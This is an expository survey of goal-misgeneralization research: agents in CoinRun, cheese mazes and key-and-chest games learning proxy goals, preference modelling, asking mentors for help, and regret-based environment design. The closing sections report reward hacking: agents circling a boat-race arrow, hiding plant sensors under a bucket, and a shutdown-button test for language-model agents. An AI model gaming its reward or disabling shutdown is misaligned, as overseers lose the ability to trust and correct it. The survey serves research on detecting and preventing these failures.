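An agent trained with a correct reward may learn any of several goals that earn the same return in training, just as a mouse whose cheese was always in the corner may learn to seek either the cheese or the corner. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a program that books flights for a user, Alice, after observing two of her past choices.

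| | Nonstop, at night | One stop, at night | One stop, by day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in the first choice | 7 (chosen) | 4 | 8 |
| Prices in the second choice | 8 (chosen) | 5 | 7 |

The program scores each flight by weighting its price, its stops and whether it flies at night, and searches for weights that reproduce Alice's choices. Her real preferences correspond to weights of −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. In the first choice, these weights give the flights scores of −10, −12 and −13, and the nonstop flight wins. Weights of +1, −5 and +2 give scores of 9, 1 and 3, so the nonstop flight still wins, as it does in the second choice. But a program with these weights favors expensive night flights. Alice's choices don't rule out these weights, because she never had to choose between two nonstop flights.

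Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, the training environment must be varied enough that the agent's skills still work when the environment changes, since otherwise the agent may only memorize a sequence of moves. Second, some proxy must correlate with the true reward in training but not after the change. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, so the conditions can't be used to predict which goal an agent will learn. That depends on the biases of the network and the training algorithm, and partly on chance, such as the network's random starting weights. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the true reward when the proxy uses simpler features or when the agent achieves it more often.

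### The first demonstrations

Langosco and colleagues provided the first experimental demonstrations of agents learning the wrong goal, using four modified video games. In each game, they trained an agent on game images with a correct reward, usually for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. They then changed the levels and observed the agent without training it further.

| Game | Training levels | Changed levels | What the agent did |
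|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the right end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | Yellow diagonal line in a random place | Yellow gem and red diagonal line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

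In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the coin. An agent that just runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the share of coins collected is hard to interpret without a comparison. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, they also made the coin invisible, and the agent earned almost the same reward. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) compared a trained agent with a program that only moves and jumps to the right. The agent collected the coin in 59.1% of levels and the program in 55.5%. The agent's skill at avoiding monsters could explain the difference.

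Without the comparison, 59% might not look like a failure. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition combines a statistical test for goal-directed behavior with a requirement of low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally define "low".

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and doing so more often reduced it further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20% of each level, and the resulting agent collected coins anywhere. The maze agent needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and the agent kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large. In these experiments, the researchers knew which feature to vary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied regret-based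 training, which is meant to find useful levels automatically.

The keys-and-chests game shows that an agent can learn a proxy that doesn't perfectly match the true reward. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Chests were plentiful during training, so most of what the agent had to do to earn reward was collect keys. When the environment changed so that keys were plentiful, half of them were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

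### When the situation changes during a run

Shah and colleagues built a similar case in which the change comes from running the agent for longer. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. The agent can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters are around and apples once they are gone.

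The researchers trained one agent on runs of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and then tested it on runs of 200 steps. Trained agents had often destroyed every monster by step 25, but this agent kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step runs. Shields had never directly earned it any reward. Agents trained on 100-step runs behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step runs, because they had experienced the period after the monsters were gone.

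The short-run agent collected fewer shields than an agent that always put shields first would have, so its behavior fell between the two goals. Its training also included some evidence for the right goal, since the agent was rewarded for the apples it ate. This evidence had little effect on what it learned, because an agent that always put shields first would still have scored well in 25 steps.

This kind of failure can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic problems, each with two unknown values that it had to ask the user for. It handled problems with one or three unknowns correctly. When a problem had no unknowns, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" before answering.

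### One agent can have several goals

These descriptions assign each agent a single goal, but two further experiments suggest this is too simple. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents using an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether the coin was present made no discernible difference to them across 950 images.

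The researchers then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had learned the same goal as the critic, the agent should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, in all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right, although the critic's estimate had peaked just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being next to the wall. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have predicted the wrong behavior.

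*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which was trained with the cheese in a 5×5 region at the upper right. In about 5,000 test mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner split, the agent reached the cheese about 71% of the time. A simple statistical model given only three distances, including the distance from the split to the cheese, predicted the agent's choice 82% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close, even when the researchers controlled for path length.

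They also found 11 channels, out of 128 in the middle of the network, whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. To test whether these channels affected behavior, they replaced the channels' activity with activity recorded in a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Raising a single number in one channel often sent the agent to a chosen part of the maze, though some places were hard to steer it to.

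This agent had learned to pursue both the cheese and the corner, and the maze's layout influenced which one it went for. A test on only a few mazes could therefore make it look either well trained or entirely misguided, depending on where the cheese was.

### Predicting what an agent will pursue

In the experiments described above, researchers chose a proxy in advance and checked whether the agent followed it. Brown and Young instead tried to map an agent's preferences and predict them from its training. They trained 12 agents, each to reach an object with a different combination of color and shape, using three colors and four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which made 96 more agents, for a total of 108. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps.

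Every agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair. Some of the objects had a color or shape that no agent had been trained to reach. Each agent's preference score for an object, V, uses the scale for chess ratings, so the probability of choosing A over B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

A lead of 400 points means the agent should choose A about 91% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs. On the rest, the scores were 89.7% accurate, excluding near-ties, in which the choice rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. This figure also covers 190 additional agents, many of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

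#### How early goals persist

Agents kept pursuing features of their first goal after training on a second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly favored blue objects and diamonds. An agent trained first on red diamonds and then on red crosses, which share a color, favored red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

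Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small model of learning. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of a weight for its color and a weight for its shape. All weights start at 0, and training on an object raises its two weights equally until their sum reaches 1.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamonds only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
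| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

After training on red diamonds, a red cross is already worth 0.5 because it is red. The second stage adds the other 0.5, split equally between red and the cross shape, while the weight for diamonds stays at 0.5. In this simplified version, a red diamond ends up worth 1.25 and a red cross worth 1, so the agent would favor its old goal over the one it was last trained on. Its performance in the second stage would not reveal this, because those mazes contained no diamonds.

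The order of training matters in this example only because both goals are red. If an agent trains on blue diamonds and red crosses, every weight ends at 0.5 in either order. Brown and Young likewise found strong effects of order in their agents only when the two goals shared a feature.

Brown and Young's full model lets some features gain weight faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. It uses the same 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. Its average prediction error, measured by KL divergence, was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating all outcomes as equally likely. A version that used only the last training stage had an error of 0.204, so the earlier stage clearly matters. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, at 0.153, so order has a fairly small effect overall. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to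 agents with one training stage, it still predicted the behavior of agents with two stages much better than the equal-chance baseline did.

All of these agents used the same network design and training algorithm, in small mazes, and the researchers trained each agent only once.

### Color or shape?

Langosco and colleagues' agent chose color over shape 89% of the time across 102 runs in which it didn't have to cross the red line to reach the gem. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more. The results differ partly because the researchers used different colors and shapes. In Brown and Young's mazes, crosses had the strongest influence and black, the color of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on red crosses favored crosses over red objects, but one trained on red diamonds favored red objects over diamonds.

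Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated the original result by training over 1,000 agents. They noticed that the game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which makes lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training levels.

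Most of these agents still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line. This is hard to explain as a preference for either color or shape, because an agent that cares about yellow should choose the gem both times, and one that cares about lines should choose the line both times.

The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and a yellow object appears in both the red and the green grid. An agent can learn to find the yellow line using either one. If it relies on the green grid, then on a black background it can detect a yellow gem or a green line, but not a red line. If the environment contains a yellow gem and a red line, it will therefore go to the gem.

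To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red and a green line. The agents were split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. The strength of an agent's preference for the green line accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The choice of grid therefore explains much, but not all, of the apparent preference for color. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

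The two findings are compatible, but neither establishes a general rule about color and shape. Langosco and colleagues' result depends heavily on how a computer encodes yellow. Brown and Young's result is an average over many agents, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But they attribute it to the type of network they used, and it could also depend on how they drew the objects.

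In another experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents in the same way to reach a white line. Exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Testing one agent therefore doesn't establish what another will do, even if they differ only in their seed.

### Can an agent notice the change and ask for help?

An agent could stop and ask for help when something looks unfamiliar, even if its designers didn't foresee the change. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. The main agent trained with the coin always at the right end of the level, and a second agent, the expert, trained with the coin in random places. In 1,000 levels where the coin had been moved, the main agent could ask the expert to choose its next action. The researchers compared methods for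 deciding when to ask, all of which asked equally often.

They began with five measures of how uncertain the agent was about its next action. Using any of the five increased the number of coins collected by about the same amount. But the agent mostly asked for help when it reached the right wall, after it had run past the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view. A misplaced coin doesn't make an agent uncertain if its policy is to run right wherever the coin is.

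The researchers then tried an anomaly detector, a separate network trained to flag observations unlike those in training. It worked better on the agent's internal representation of the image than on the image itself, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels, but it still did no better than asking the expert for help at random moments. Asking at random clearly beat the five uncertainty measures, probably because it spread the requests over the whole level, so the expert stepped in before the agent had missed the coin.

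Trinh and colleagues trained two more networks to decide when to ask, using the test levels themselves, which a designer normally couldn't do. Both far outperformed the other methods, which showed that much better timing was possible. The network that received the image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The network that received the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were.

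Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation doesn't seem to include the coin. They inferred this from the timing of the second network's help requests, not from examining the representation directly, but it fits with Langosco and colleagues' finding that the coin made no difference to the critic. Mini and colleagues' maze agent did track the cheese, probably because the cheese moved around within the 5×5 region, so locating it was useful in training, whereas the CoinRun agent could find the coin just by running to the wall. If so, an agent is least able to detect changes in features it didn't need to track during training.

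Later work has not found a reliable method for deciding when to ask for help. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random, at a well-chosen frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several. In 10 environments, policies trained with access to the expert and the test levels did substantially better. However, these results mostly concern missing skills rather than wrong goals. In the paper's version of CoinRun, for example, the test levels differ from the training levels in difficulty, not in where the coin is.

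*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also addresses when to ask, from a theoretical angle. Its agent follows its own policy in states close to ones it has already asked about and asks a mentor otherwise, with the aim of avoiding catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would. Whether this helps with a wrong goal depends largely on how the agent measures closeness. If the coin's position barely affects the measure, a level with a moved coin will count as familiar, so the agent won't ask for help.

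Another option is to ask a person about the goal instead of the next action. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping every goal that fits the training data and consulting a person when those goals conflict. Armstrong and colleagues did something like this with a proprietary algorithm from their company, Aligned AI. After training, their agent explored 50 levels in which the coin had been moved, and it received no reward there. The algorithm then produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right end of the level. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures.

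After the right candidate was selected, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps and then collected the coin in 71.7% of levels, up from 59.1%. Without the person's answer, an agent that maximized the average of the two candidates reached 65.4%. The person has to do very little, but the agent didn't have to detect the change itself, because the researchers gave it the new levels to explore. The approach also works only if the right goal is among the candidates.

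## Can adversarially chosen training environments prevent the wrong goal?

The CoinRun researchers chose to vary the coin's position in the training levels, but a designer who doesn't know which proxy goal an agent might learn can't choose which feature to vary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose leaving the choice to an adversary, a program that searches for levels where the current agent gets much less reward than it could. If a mouse goes to the corner of a maze and ignores the cheese, it misses the most reward in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. The adversary should keep choosing those mazes until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

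This gap is the agent's regret. The statistician Leonard Savage discussed minimizing worst-case regret as a decision rule in 1951. Since 2020, researchers have used this rule in *unsupervised environment design*, a family of methods in which an adversary chooses an agent's training levels. They developed these methods mainly to make agents more capable in unfamiliar levels and to speed up learning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues investigated whether the methods also lead agents to learn the right goal.

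### Which levels distinguish two goals

Let J(π, θ) be the expected true return of policy π in level θ. The regret is

G(π, θ) = max_π′ J(π′, θ) − J(π, θ).

A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true reward. It is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best true return.

The words "at least one" matter when the mouse has a choice of routes. If two equally short routes lead to the corner and the cheese lies on one of them, a corner-seeking mouse may take either, so the level counts as distinguishing even though some corner-seeking mice will collect the cheese. If walls enclose the cheese, no policy can earn any reward, so the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is.

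In the dangerous distribution shift, a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing. All other levels in both sets are non-distinguishing. When C is above zero, this setup excludes levels where pursuing the proxy goal loses some reward under the intended goal, but never more than C.

### Average return and worst-case regret

Training never finds exactly the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it may stop at any policy within a tolerance ε of the best. Suppose distinguishing levels make up 1% of training (α = 0.01) and all of deployment (β = 1). Returns lie between 0 and 1, the tolerance is 0.02, and a corner-seeking mouse loses more than 0.8 in every distinguishing level.

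Standard training maximizes the average return. The corner-seeking mouse loses nothing in 99% of the training levels and at most 1 in the rest, so its average loss is at most 0.01. This is within the tolerance, so training may stop there. In deployment, the same mouse loses more than 0.8 on average.

The general proof follows the same steps, using a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in every level and loses more than C in distinguishing levels. Its average loss is at most α in training and more than βC in deployment. So if α ≤ ε, approximately maximizing the average return can produce a policy that pursues the proxy goal.

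Now suppose that training instead looks for a policy that solves

min_π max_θ G(π, θ),

again to within 0.02. The mouse observes the whole maze, so a single policy can take the best route in every level, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy that training accepts therefore has a regret of at most 0.02 in every level. Its average regret over the deployment levels is also at most 0.02, whatever the mix. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret above 0.8 in distinguishing levels, so it fails this test.

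This proof doesn't use α, β or any fact about the proxy goal, so the guarantee covers every shift among levels available to the adversary. Conversely, a policy that comes within ε of the best return under every possible mix of levels must have a worst-case regret of at most ε. If the adversary is imperfect and finds levels whose regret is within 0.05 of the maximum, the bound only loosens from 0.02 to 0.07.

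However, the same tolerance is much stricter in the second theorem, where training has to come within 0.02 of the best return in every level, however rare. The theorem doesn't show that any training method can do this. The first theorem shows only that a wrong goal is possible, not that it is likely.

Adding distinguishing levels to ordinary training helps, but the trained mouse can still fail in some of them. A mouse that fails in all of them loses more than 0.8α on average, so it exceeds the tolerance once α reaches 2.5%. Even at α = 10%, though, a mouse that fails in a fifth of the distinguishing levels stays within the tolerance, since its average loss is at most 0.02.

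### Why training might stop at the corner

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, give a reason to expect agents to learn the wrong goal in particular. They trained agents in a simplified cheese maze with no inner walls. When they placed the cheese at random in 60% of levels and in the top left corner in the rest, many agents went through the same stages. At first the agents moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Then they headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it was on a shortest route. They went straight to the cheese only later. Each stage lasted a long time and ended abruptly.

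Their explanation is that the corner-seeking policy is simpler. For an idealized learner that updates on n runs, they prove that a simpler policy with higher average regret can win as long as

n / ln n < (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret).

They estimated complexity from how the regret changes as the network's weights change, and found averages of about 28, 126 and 329 for the three stages. The last two differ by about 203. If going to the corner lowers the average return by 0.01, the idealized learner switches to the cheese after about 250,000 runs. If it lowers the return by 0.1, the learner switches after about 20,000. An adversary that makes distinguishing levels more common increases this reduction, so it should make the switch happen earlier.

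That calculation is only illustrative, because Elliott and colleagues leave open how closely ordinary training follows their idealized learner. They also chose the settings for the complexity estimates because most runs with those settings showed all the stages. With some other settings, agents skipped the corner-seeking stage.

### How the adversary chooses levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary random sampling, called domain randomization, with two regret-based methods. Both keep a store of 4,096 levels and repeat a cycle of sampling, scoring and training.

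In the sampling step, the program generates a batch of new mazes with the same share of distinguishing levels as ordinary training. The current agent runs through them but doesn't learn from them yet. The program then estimates the agent's regret in each maze, keeps the mazes with the highest estimates, and discards lower-scoring ones from the store.

In the training step, the program draws mazes from the store. It favors those with high regret and, to a lesser extent, those it hasn't used for a while, because their scores may be out of date. The agent trains on these mazes, and the program updates their scores. Once the agent has learned to do well in a maze, that maze's regret falls and another can take its place.

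The simpler method, robust prioritized level replay (PLR), does only this. It can repeat a distinguishing level many times, but only after the random generator has produced one. The second method, ACCEL, also edits the levels it has just used for training. It makes 12 small random changes to each, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting position, and scores the result. In the main experiments the edits never moved the cheese, so an edited copy of a distinguishing level nearly always remained distinguishing.

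This copying matters when distinguishing levels are very rare. With the settings used for the cheese mazes, ACCEL samples about 1.6 million new levels in a full training run. If one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, it will sample only about 16 of them.

The remaining difficulty is the score, since calculating regret requires the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two versions. One computes the best return exactly, using an algorithm that finds the shortest route. This is feasible in a small maze but not in most tasks. The other uses the highest return that any run has achieved in that level so far:

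estimated regret = highest return so far − current average return.

Suppose the cheese is 20 steps away from a mouse that usually goes to the corner. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.999, reaching the cheese by a shortest route earns 0.98. If the mouse does this by chance in one run out of 20, its average return is about 0.05. Its estimated regret is then 0.93, which is correct because a single successful run is enough to establish the return the mouse could have earned.

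### Results in three mazes

The experiments used 13×13 mazes with three proxy goals. Two of the setups adapt games from Langosco and colleagues' original experiments fairly directly. The third replaces the choice between a line and a gem with a choice between cheese and a dish, where touching either ends the run. The last column gives roughly what share of randomly sampled levels had to be distinguishing levels for agents to generalize correctly.

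| Maze | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese at top left | Cheese anywhere | Go to the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | Go to the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 10% |

The regret-based methods worked with rarer distinguishing levels. With the cheese in the corner, all of them worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. The regret-based methods did better because the adversary selected distinguishing levels more often than random sampling did, except in one case.

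At low shares, the agents failed mostly because they pursued the wrong goal. They still did well in ordinary levels, and when Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored them on reaching the corner or the dish in distinguishing levels, these proxy scores rose as true returns fell. The proxy goal is harder to score with keys and chests, so there the researchers counted the keys agents were carrying.

Regret-based training took nearly twice as long because the agent also had to run through levels just to score them. To check whether ordinary training would catch up with more time, the researchers extended it in the dish maze from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, the agents gradually stopped going to the dish. When such levels were rarer, the longer training still fell short of what most regret-based methods had achieved in 200 million steps.

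The dish maze also shows how much the result depends on what the agent observes. To make the dish prominent, the researchers included its position six times in the agent's input, compared with once for the cheese. With only one copy of the dish's position, even random sampling was fairly robust at low shares. Adding copies made random sampling much more likely to produce dish-seeking agents but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

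None of this establishes the worst-case guarantee in the theorem. For the corner maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one agent from each training setup and moved the cheese to every open square in a single layout. More advanced methods handled more positions, but some agents still failed at certain positions. The theorem would rule out such failures if training had reached a small worst-case regret.

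An adversary may also start correcting a wrong goal only after the agent has learned it, and Brown and Young's agents kept the goals they learned early. But the second stage of their training usually gave them no reason to abandon the first goal, whereas a distinguishing level directly penalizes going to the corner.

### Why the regret estimate failed with keys and chests

Keys and chests was the exception. ACCEL did worse there than random sampling when it used estimated regret but did well when it used exact regret, so the adversary was selecting environments based on inaccurate regret estimates.

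In the cheese mazes, one lucky run reveals the best return. In a level with ten keys and only three chests, the agent has to find several chests quickly to get the best return, which rarely happens by chance. Suppose the best possible return in such a level is 2.9, the agent averages 1.0, and its best run so far earned 1.2. The estimated regret is 0.2, although the true regret is 1.9. Good runs are more common in an ordinary level with ten chests. If the agent averages 2.3 and its best run earned 2.8, the estimate is 0.5. The adversary then chooses the ordinary level, where the agent has much less to learn.

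Editing levels can make this worse. ACCEL fills its store with variations of high-scoring levels, so a biased score gives it more and more of the wrong ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that minimax regret should work better as AI systems improve, because more capable systems will also make more capable adversaries. But this depends on estimating regret accurately, since in the keys and chests experiment the more flexible adversary did more harm when its estimate was wrong.

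Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) also found problems with regret estimates. In *No Regrets*, they examined a simulated robot that navigates using distance sensors. They collected 2,500 levels, ranging from those the robot never solved to those it always solved, and calculated the scores that regret-based methods would give them. One standard score is the highest return so far minus the return the agent's network predicts. It was slightly higher for levels the robot solved more often, so much of the training went to levels it had already mastered.

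The error there probably came from the subtracted term, because the robot's network predicted returns poorly from its limited view. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoided that problem by subtracting a measured average, but their estimate went wrong in the first term, the highest return so far. Training on regret worked well where Rutherford and colleagues could compute it exactly, which also suggests that the estimates were the weak part.

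Rutherford and colleagues instead favor levels that the agent solves about half the time. They score each level as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, so the score is highest at p = 0.5. This trained more capable agents than the regret estimates did in all four of their domains, but it may be less suitable for finding a wrong goal. A level where a corner-seeking mouse finds displaced cheese in 5% of runs scores about 0.05, while a level it solves half the time scores 0.25, even though the mouse's true regret is much larger in the first level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied this kind of score for goal misgeneralization.

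*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) uses a task closer to keys and chests. Its mazes contain a key and a locked door, but in most random layouts the agent can walk around the door and ignore the key. The few layouts that require the key are the hardest to learn. PLR with the standard scores performed extremely poorly. The paper's new score compares the agent's return with the highest return its network predicted along the way, so it depends less on the agent having a very good run. With this score, PLR did better than the other existing methods.

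They also trained a generator that builds each maze as the agent explores it. Its advantage grew as the mazes became larger, because random sampling then produces useful layouts less often. Training took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL.

Mead and colleagues didn't test whether agents learned a wrong goal, and one part of their score could cause a problem if agents did. The score is zero for any level the agent has never solved, which is meant to exclude impossible mazes. If a corner-seeking mouse has never found the cheese in a distinguishing level, this rule would discard that level too.

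### Why not minimize the return?

An adversary could avoid estimating the best possible return by simply choosing levels where the agent earns the least. The agent would then maximize its worst-case return:

max_π min_θ J(π, θ).

Choosing training environments adversarially resembles the perturbation problem, but perturbation attackers work within limits that usually leave the task possible. An adversary that designs whole levels can make the task impossible, for example by walling off the cheese.

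If the adversary can choose a maze where the cheese is unreachable, every policy has a worst-case return of zero, so by this standard a corner-seeking mouse is as good as any other. Removing impossible mazes only partly solves the problem. If the hardest remaining maze allows a return of at most 0.3, a policy that earns 0.3 in every maze has the best possible worst-case return, even if it could earn 0.9 in some of them. Regret avoids this problem because it measures the gap between the best possible return in a maze and the return the policy earns there. An impossible maze has zero regret, so an adversary that maximizes regret won't favor it.

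Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this by replacing the regret score in PLR and two versions of ACCEL with the negative of the agent's return. In the corner maze, unsolvable levels eventually made up about 80% of the stored levels under most training mixes, whereas 18% of the corner levels that the generator produces are unsolvable. The proportion in the store fell toward 50% as the share of distinguishing levels rose, probably because walls cut off a corner more easily than the middle of a maze.

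The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary levels, probably because they almost never received a reward during training. When the same methods used regret as the score, they quickly removed unsolvable levels from the store.

### When the agent can't observe everything

The guarantee of near-zero regret assumes that the agent observes the whole level. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) give an example where the agent can't. Some levels are T-shaped mazes where it has to turn left or right without any sign of which is correct. It receives 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the other. Its best worst-case strategy is to choose at random, which earns 0 on average and leaves a regret of 1 that no training can remove.

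The other levels are ordinary mazes with a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal, so their regret can't exceed 0.9. An adversary that maximizes regret therefore keeps choosing T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn. The agent could fail in every ordinary maze and still have the lowest possible worst-case regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem for partly hidden levels allows for this by adding the difference in unavoidable regret to the bound. Here, the difference between T-mazes and ordinary mazes is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the ordinary ones.

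Beukman and colleagues hold the agent's behavior fixed in every situation that can arise in the T-mazes, then minimize the worst-case regret over the remaining levels. They repeat this until no levels remain. In environments with a lot of unavoidable regret, their method clearly outperformed standard regret-based training.

### What the designer still has to supply

An adversary can correct a wrong goal only if it can reach levels that expose the error. When every training level had the cheese in the corner and edits never moved it, the regret-based methods failed, as random sampling did. ACCEL succeeded from the same kind of starting levels when its edits could move the cheese anywhere.

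So the designer doesn't have to know that the corner is a proxy goal, but does have to build a generator that can move the cheese. In another experiment, the generator placed the cheese only within a limited region around the corner, and the researchers then tested the agents with cheese placed anywhere. Random sampling did badly for every region size, and the regret-based methods succeeded only in some cases. For cases where every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest other approaches, such as asking an expert for help.

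The reward also has to be correct in the levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. If a designer rewards the mouse for reaching the corner, a mouse that goes straight there has zero regret wherever the cheese is. The adversary would look for mazes where the mouse has trouble reaching the corner, and training on them would make it better at pursuing the wrong objective.

A learned reward could even lead the adversary to train a good agent to behave badly. The reward model for the feeding robot gave higher scores as the spoon moved behind the patient's head. Under that reward, a robot that correctly stopped at the mouth would have positive regret, and the adversary would favor situations where continuing past the mouth earned the most reward.

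Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in unusual situations, and their adversary searches for such situations. They suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in the rare levels that distinguish it from a proxy, and encourage safe behavior there.

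## How can an experiment tell the failures apart?

An agent may score low in a changed environment because it can no longer act competently there, because someone has tampered with its observations, or because it is competently pursuing a goal other than the intended one. To tell these causes apart, an experiment needs more than one score and comparisons in which only one factor changes.

### A score hidden from the agent

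*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) introduces a set of grid worlds, none larger than 10 by 10 squares, each with two scoring functions. The agent learns from the reward function and never observes the performance function, which represents the true reward. The paper calls a task a *specification problem* if the two functions differ and a *robustness problem* if they are identical.

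In the boat race, a specification problem, the agent should sail clockwise around a small track. It earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the arrow's direction and loses 1 point per step, so going back and forth over one arrow earns as much as sailing laps. The performance function measures clockwise progress instead. In the lava world, a robustness problem, the agent learns to cross a bridge over lava and is then tested with the bridge one square higher or lower.

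Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. In the boat race, both learned to move back and forth over an arrow. In a world where they were supposed to water tomatoes, both put a bucket over their heads, which made every plant look watered. In the lava test, where reaching the goal earns 50 points, A2C averaged −78.5 and Rainbow −72.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until the run ended.

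The lava results look like capability failures, but the two categories don't establish that. By this definition, an agent has a robustness problem if it fails even though its reward and performance functions are identical. That includes a mouse that learns to seek the corner under a correct reward, a mouse that gets lost, and a mouse given a doctored picture. The hidden score can be used to detect a wrong reward, but not to tell these other failures apart.

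*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) repeated these tests with language models, which received a text map and a list of actions but no description of the task. One world has a tile that may shut the agent down and a button that disables the tile. A safe agent does not press the button. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41 on the hidden function, about the maximum, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an item to collect. A high score on the hidden function can therefore result from a misunderstanding.

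In the boat race, GPT-5-mini ended up shuttling between two squares, which Çağatan and Zhao describe as reward hacking. But it earned only 9.4 points of observed reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24.1 by sailing laps. Shuttling for all 50 steps would have earned 25 points (3 every second step, minus 1 per step). GPT-5-mini did badly on both scores, so its result looks more like a lack of skill or information than successful optimization of a proxy reward.

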